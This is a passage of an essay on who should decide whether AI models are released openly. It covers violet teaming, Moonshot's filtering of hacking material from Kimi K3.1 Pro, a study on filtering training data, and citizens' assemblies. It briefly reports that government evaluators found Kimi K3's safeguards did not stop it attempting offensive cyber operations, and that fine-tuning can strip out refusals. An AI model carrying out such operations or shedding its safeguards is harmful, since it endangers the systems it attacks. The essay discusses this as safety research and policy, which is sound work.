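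Ovadya proposed violet teaming, a name that combines red teaming with blue teaming, the security industry's term for defending a system. A violet team works out how a model could harm an institution or a public good, then helps build the defence. Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 14* dates his WIRED essay on the idea to 29 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out.

His example was fraud and manipulation. A language model can write persuasive messages to many people at once, but it can also read large amounts of text and look for signs of a scam or disinformation campaign. A red team would show that the model can write such messages, and the developer would try to prevent that. A violet team would also get the model to people who could build a detector, for instance at a messaging company, and help them deploy it.

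Ovadya wanted as much of this as possible to happen before release, but defenders can also use a model afterwards. If its weights are open, they can cheaply adapt it to detect scams and run it on private messages without sending them to an outside company. But scammers can use their own copies to practise evading detection.

Violet teaming has other limits. It works best when an institution can use software to block the harm, and helps less when the remedy is a new law or a change in how people judge evidence. A detector that flags too many honest messages may itself do damage. Giving more people early access also makes a leak more likely. Ovadya said in the interview that many people had called for slower development of systems like GPT-4, "but the economic incentives aren't there". Violet teaming has the same problem, because a company that delays a launch to help banks bears the cost while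 the banks and their customers get most of the benefit. Ovadya took the weak incentives as a reason to build defences quickly, but did not explain in the interview how to make companies take part.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

A recent release from China combines several items on the 2019 menu. On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised the weights by 4 November, and it published them that day. They are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot therefore had 12 days to watch people use the model on its own servers before it released the weights, which is little time to find serious faults or prepare defences.

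Moonshot took the more unusual step earlier, when it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and simulated training tasks while trying to preserve its general coding ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Filtering had a real but modest effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks and a version trained without filtering solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement and the rest reached the public. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer that wants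 a strong coding model can remove only part of its hacking ability. This is the conflation problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described in 2019.

Moonshot's stated aim is close to a test of marginal risk. Constantin reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same benchmark, so the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten it and the filtered one did not. The cuts worked by that standard, but as with other tests of marginal risk, a developer can pass while publishing a model far better at hacking than its own last one.

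Filtering could still be more durable than teaching a model to refuse. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to the US standards agency NIST. Further training can undo even refusals that work, because the knowledge remains in the weights, whereas an attacker would have to teach the material to a model that never learned it.

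O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool.

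These results may not carry over to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models, whereas Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so any hacking ability K3 already had probably remained. Biological facts are also easier to filter out than hacking skills, which overlap with programming. Moonshot's 81% figure is for the model as released. To learn how long the protection lasts, someone would have to retrain the public weights on hacking material and run the test again.

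## Who should decide whether a model is released

In his March 2023 interview with McCarty Carino, Ovadya rejected both giving everyone access and trusting companies as answers to who should control generative AI. Either way, the company that built the model still decides for everyone else.

He had made a similar point about Stability AI the month before. Loizos (2023), in *Can 'we the people' keep AI in check?*, reported for TechCrunch that Emad Mostaque had repeatedly called his company more democratic than OpenAI because anyone could use Stability AI's models, while OpenAI served only countries where it could provide "safe access". Ovadya thought Stability AI should instead find out "what people really want" through a democratic process. He wanted the same from OpenAI, which was then facing complaints of liberal bias, and said that having "a really concrete answer" about how it sets its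 policies would help the company.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The four goals that Seger and colleagues distinguished in *Democratising AI* can conflict. Open release directly helps more people use AI and take part in developing it, although people can also take part through joint projects such as BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers made. Sharing the profits is a separate goal, for which the paper suggests taxes or a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous windfall. Open release can conflict with the fourth goal, democratic governance, because the public might choose to restrict some models if it had a say.

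Seger and colleagues put governance first because wider access can do good or harm. They reasoned that whether it is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, and that a democratic process is the way to find out what those people accept. They pointed out that societies already restrict some medicines, nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous materials. The aim is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even if they dislike the result.

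They also worried that a single company could harm everyone else. Their example was the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attributed largely to BP's cost-cutting. Competition could push AI developers into similarly rash releases.

The argument is a good objection to Mostaque's use of the word "democratic". He had warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", but Stability AI was also unelected when it released Stable Diffusion.

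The argument is less secure as a ranking of values. Someone who uses an open model to preserve a failing voice benefits whether or not any public has approved, so not all the value of access comes from collective consent. A majority might also restrict a tool that matters a great deal to a minority. Seger and colleagues mentioned constitutional protections for individuals and minorities, but did not explain how these would limit a decision about access to models. The argument also lacks a default for the usual case, in which nobody has asked the public and a developer has no more of a mandate to withhold a model than to publish it.

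### Open release as a check on power

The best argument against restricting open release is that restriction gives a few companies too much power. A company that keeps its weights private sets the terms for everyone who uses or studies the model. A government that wants to censor or monitor users then needs to pressure only a handful of companies. Open weights let users avoid this control by running their own copy, while an assembly's recommendation protects them only if someone acts on it.

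In evidence for a US House hearing in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) said it released models openly "to promote access for all" and so that developers could freely adapt them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said open weights make it easier for researchers to find flaws. Concentration of power may also be as hard to reverse as an open release, because a company that gains a long lead while nobody can copy its models might become too powerful for a later government to control.

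Ovadya shares part of this concern. In his *Journal of Democracy* article, he described two routes to a dystopian future. One was "autocratic centralization", in which powerful companies or authoritarian states control the most powerful systems. The other was "ungovernable decentralization", in which everyone has unrestricted access to them and some people cause massive, irreversible harm.

Open release is a partial check on companies. It gives people control over their own copy of a model but no say in what the developer trains next. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so many will depend on a company to host it, although they can choose among hosts. The check is most valuable when a model's potential for harm is modest. If a model lets one person harm thousands, being able to change suppliers doesn't help the victims.

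In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed addressing the concentration of power by having outside bodies run shared standards for release, instead of each research group making its own rules. That would make decisions less arbitrary, though the experts running the standards would also be unelected. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper that Ovadya co-signed, recommended that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities agree on which parts of a model developers can safely release. Because developers might ignore voluntary standards, it also recommended that governments enforce safety measures through liability law, licences or fines when the stakes are high enough.

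Governments, unlike assemblies, can compel developers. But Ovadya and colleagues argued in *Democratic AI is Possible* that government action is crucial but not enough, because companies know more about their models and can act faster than regulators, AI crosses borders, and politicians may try to entrench their own power.

In 2026 the decision still belongs to the developer. Moonshot, for example, chose what to filter out of Kimi K3.1 Pro and when to publish its weights. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. It does not require them to get permission before publishing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes governance as "trailing behind" on open weights and proposes a tiered system in which openness would depend on demonstrated safety and the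 risk in context, though someone would still have to decide how much safety is enough.

### How an assembly would handle a release

Ovadya would give that kind of question to a representative deliberation, often called a citizens' assembly. He described the process most fully in the *Journal of Democracy*.

A government, company or international body sets the question and identifies the population it affects. It often hires an independent organisation to run the process. The organisers then invite a random sample of that population. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), those who agree to take part enter a second lottery, which selects the members. Organisers can balance the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Ovadya gave a range of 40 to 800 members. Paying them and covering childcare makes it easier for busy or poorer people to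 accept, although some people will still refuse.

Members read briefing material and question experts and interested parties. They then work through the trade-offs in discussions led by trained facilitators and agree on recommendations. The process often takes each member 40 hours or more. Ovadya wanted the media to follow the members' progress so other people could see how the group reached conclusions that might at first seem surprising.

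A lottery is appealing because the people it selects have no donors or re-election to worry about, as the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* explains. An open consultation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. A panel of companies and campaign groups includes the main interests, but has no obvious way to decide how much weight each should get. Ovadya thought a representative group could hear from all these interests and weigh them itself.

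A government could convene 100 people to consider voice-cloning models and ask them what any laboratory must show before it publishes the weights of such a model. This would be a better question than whether a particular laboratory should release its model, because that answer would depend on test results that might soon be out of date. The members could hear from fraud investigators, patients who are losing their speech, and programmers working on languages with few speakers. They might recommend allowing publication once the main banks have stopped using voices to identify customers. Technical experts would then check whether the banks had done so.

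*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post, supports this division of labour. It argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical fault or choosing an emergency response.

An assembly could have anything from an advisory role to full control. *Democratic AI is Possible* sets out six levels, which would work as follows for a company's release decisions:

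| Level | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone |
| L1 | The company decides after hearing the assembly's advice |
| L2 | The assembly writes a rule, which applies unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | The assembly's decision binds the company, as long as it is feasible |
| L4 | A set condition, such as a model reaching a certain capability, automatically starts a binding process |
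| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues mentioned release decisions at L2 only as an example of how a company might use different levels for different subjects. They warned against giving binding power to an assembly that is badly informed or unrepresentative. They also thought the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision substantially affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out. Releasing a model that helps scammers would qualify, since people who have never used the model can still receive scam calls.

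### What assemblies have considered so far

Meta has run several large deliberations. McCarty Carino reports that it began, on Ovadya's advice, with small pilots on climate misinformation in five countries. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They met by video in 166 small groups and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The organisers surveyed participants before and after the discussions and compared them with a control group in each country.

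*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gave Meta's account of the forum's findings. Majorities in every country thought AI had had a positive impact, and that view became more common during the forum. Most participants accepted chatbots that seem human or use past conversations, as long as users know. On some questions, opinion moved by as much as 20.5%. Meta said the findings could help it plan future work but did not promise to follow them. Ovadya and colleagues placed the forum at L1.

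The forum's two main questions were about how chatbots should behave. The agenda did not include whether Meta should publish model weights, although the company had openly released Llama 2 three months earlier. The question was not on the agenda in October 2024 either, when about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. A year later the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They considered a Colorado law on systems that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than on generative AI, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

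No assembly appears to have considered whether developers should openly release a model. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) found that participants in another exercise wanted regulation and rejected a "Wild West", but that is too general to settle the question. After a 2023 order from President Biden, the US government did ask the public about open weights, in a consultation open to anyone. It had some 52 questions, and most respondents concentrated on one or two. *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of the exchange, calls it "dysfunctional".

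Ovadya's proposal is untested on the question of open release. An ordinary opinion poll would be a poor substitute because some views changed so much during Meta's forum.

### Objections to assemblies

Assemblies may be too slow. The political scientist Hélène Landemore, who supports them, wrote in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a global, in-person process would be right if the world had a few years, "but we may not have that much time". Open models are only months behind closed ones, so an assembly that took a year might rule on a model that others had already matched. Ovadya suggested holding assemblies at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, to avoid the delay of setting up a new one for each question. If an assembly has already set the conditions for release, a developer only has to wait for the tests. But conditions can go out of date as models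 and defences change, so members would have to keep revising them.

Lack of binding force is a more serious problem. Ovadya had helped Twitter prepare a pilot, but it stalled when the company changed owners in 2022 and nearly everyone he had worked with there lost their job. He later advised an OpenAI programme that funded ten projects on democratic processes. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes OpenAI as saying that these projects were not (at least for now) "intended to be binding for decisions", and criticises the approach as "too anodyne".

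Ovadya and colleagues argued that companies have good reason to share power, because doing so can be less damaging to them than new regulation or a loss of public trust. That is plausible for rules about how a chatbot talks, but less so for decisions about release, where a few months' delay could make a company lose its lead. Companies are unlikely to accept binding decisions on release unless the law requires them to, for example by making an assembly's conditions part of a licence.

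Whoever sets the question also has a lot of influence. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that deliberative groups "are not easily manipulated by elite framing", which is reassuring about the deliberation itself but does not help with questions members are never asked. Ovadya pointed to a system in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, where a smaller citizens' body chooses the questions and a larger one deliberates. For decisions about AI, members would also need evidence from independent testers, because the developer knows most about its own model and may want a particular answer.

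The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that deliberation is only one part of a healthy democracy. An assembly could advise on release, but people who disagree with the outcome still need parties, courts and a free press to challenge it.

Developers in other countries are the hardest problem. An assembly in one country has no authority over a laboratory in another. A developer that ignores restrictions others accept is an especially serious problem with open weights, because one release makes a model available everywhere. Ovadya thought the world would probably need some global agreements on developing and distributing powerful systems, but only on issues that significantly affect everyone. Countries disagree about the risks, distrust one another, and have no widely trusted way to weigh competing ethical claims.

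Ovadya hoped that a global assembly, perhaps convened by the United Nations, could find points of agreement and complement ordinary diplomacy. He acknowledged that authoritarian governments might refuse to take part, but saw some evidence that China might be open to it. Parts of the country had held deliberations, and Chinese citizens had joined a global pilot on climate.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a global assembly on how fast AI should advance. They compared the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each may settle for a hare if they expect the others to give up. On this view, companies and governments would prefer to slow down together, and race mainly because they do not trust their rivals to do the same. They therefore need credible assurance that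 their rivals will slow down more than they need a world authority to force them.

That reasoning may not apply to open release. A company that trails the leaders can win users and outside developers by publishing its weights, and it may gain even more if its rivals hold back. It would then have a reason to release even if it trusted everyone else to keep an agreement, so assurance would not be enough without enforcement. An assembly in one country could still set conditions for that country's developers, but those conditions would do little to protect its public once a foreign developer had published a similar model.
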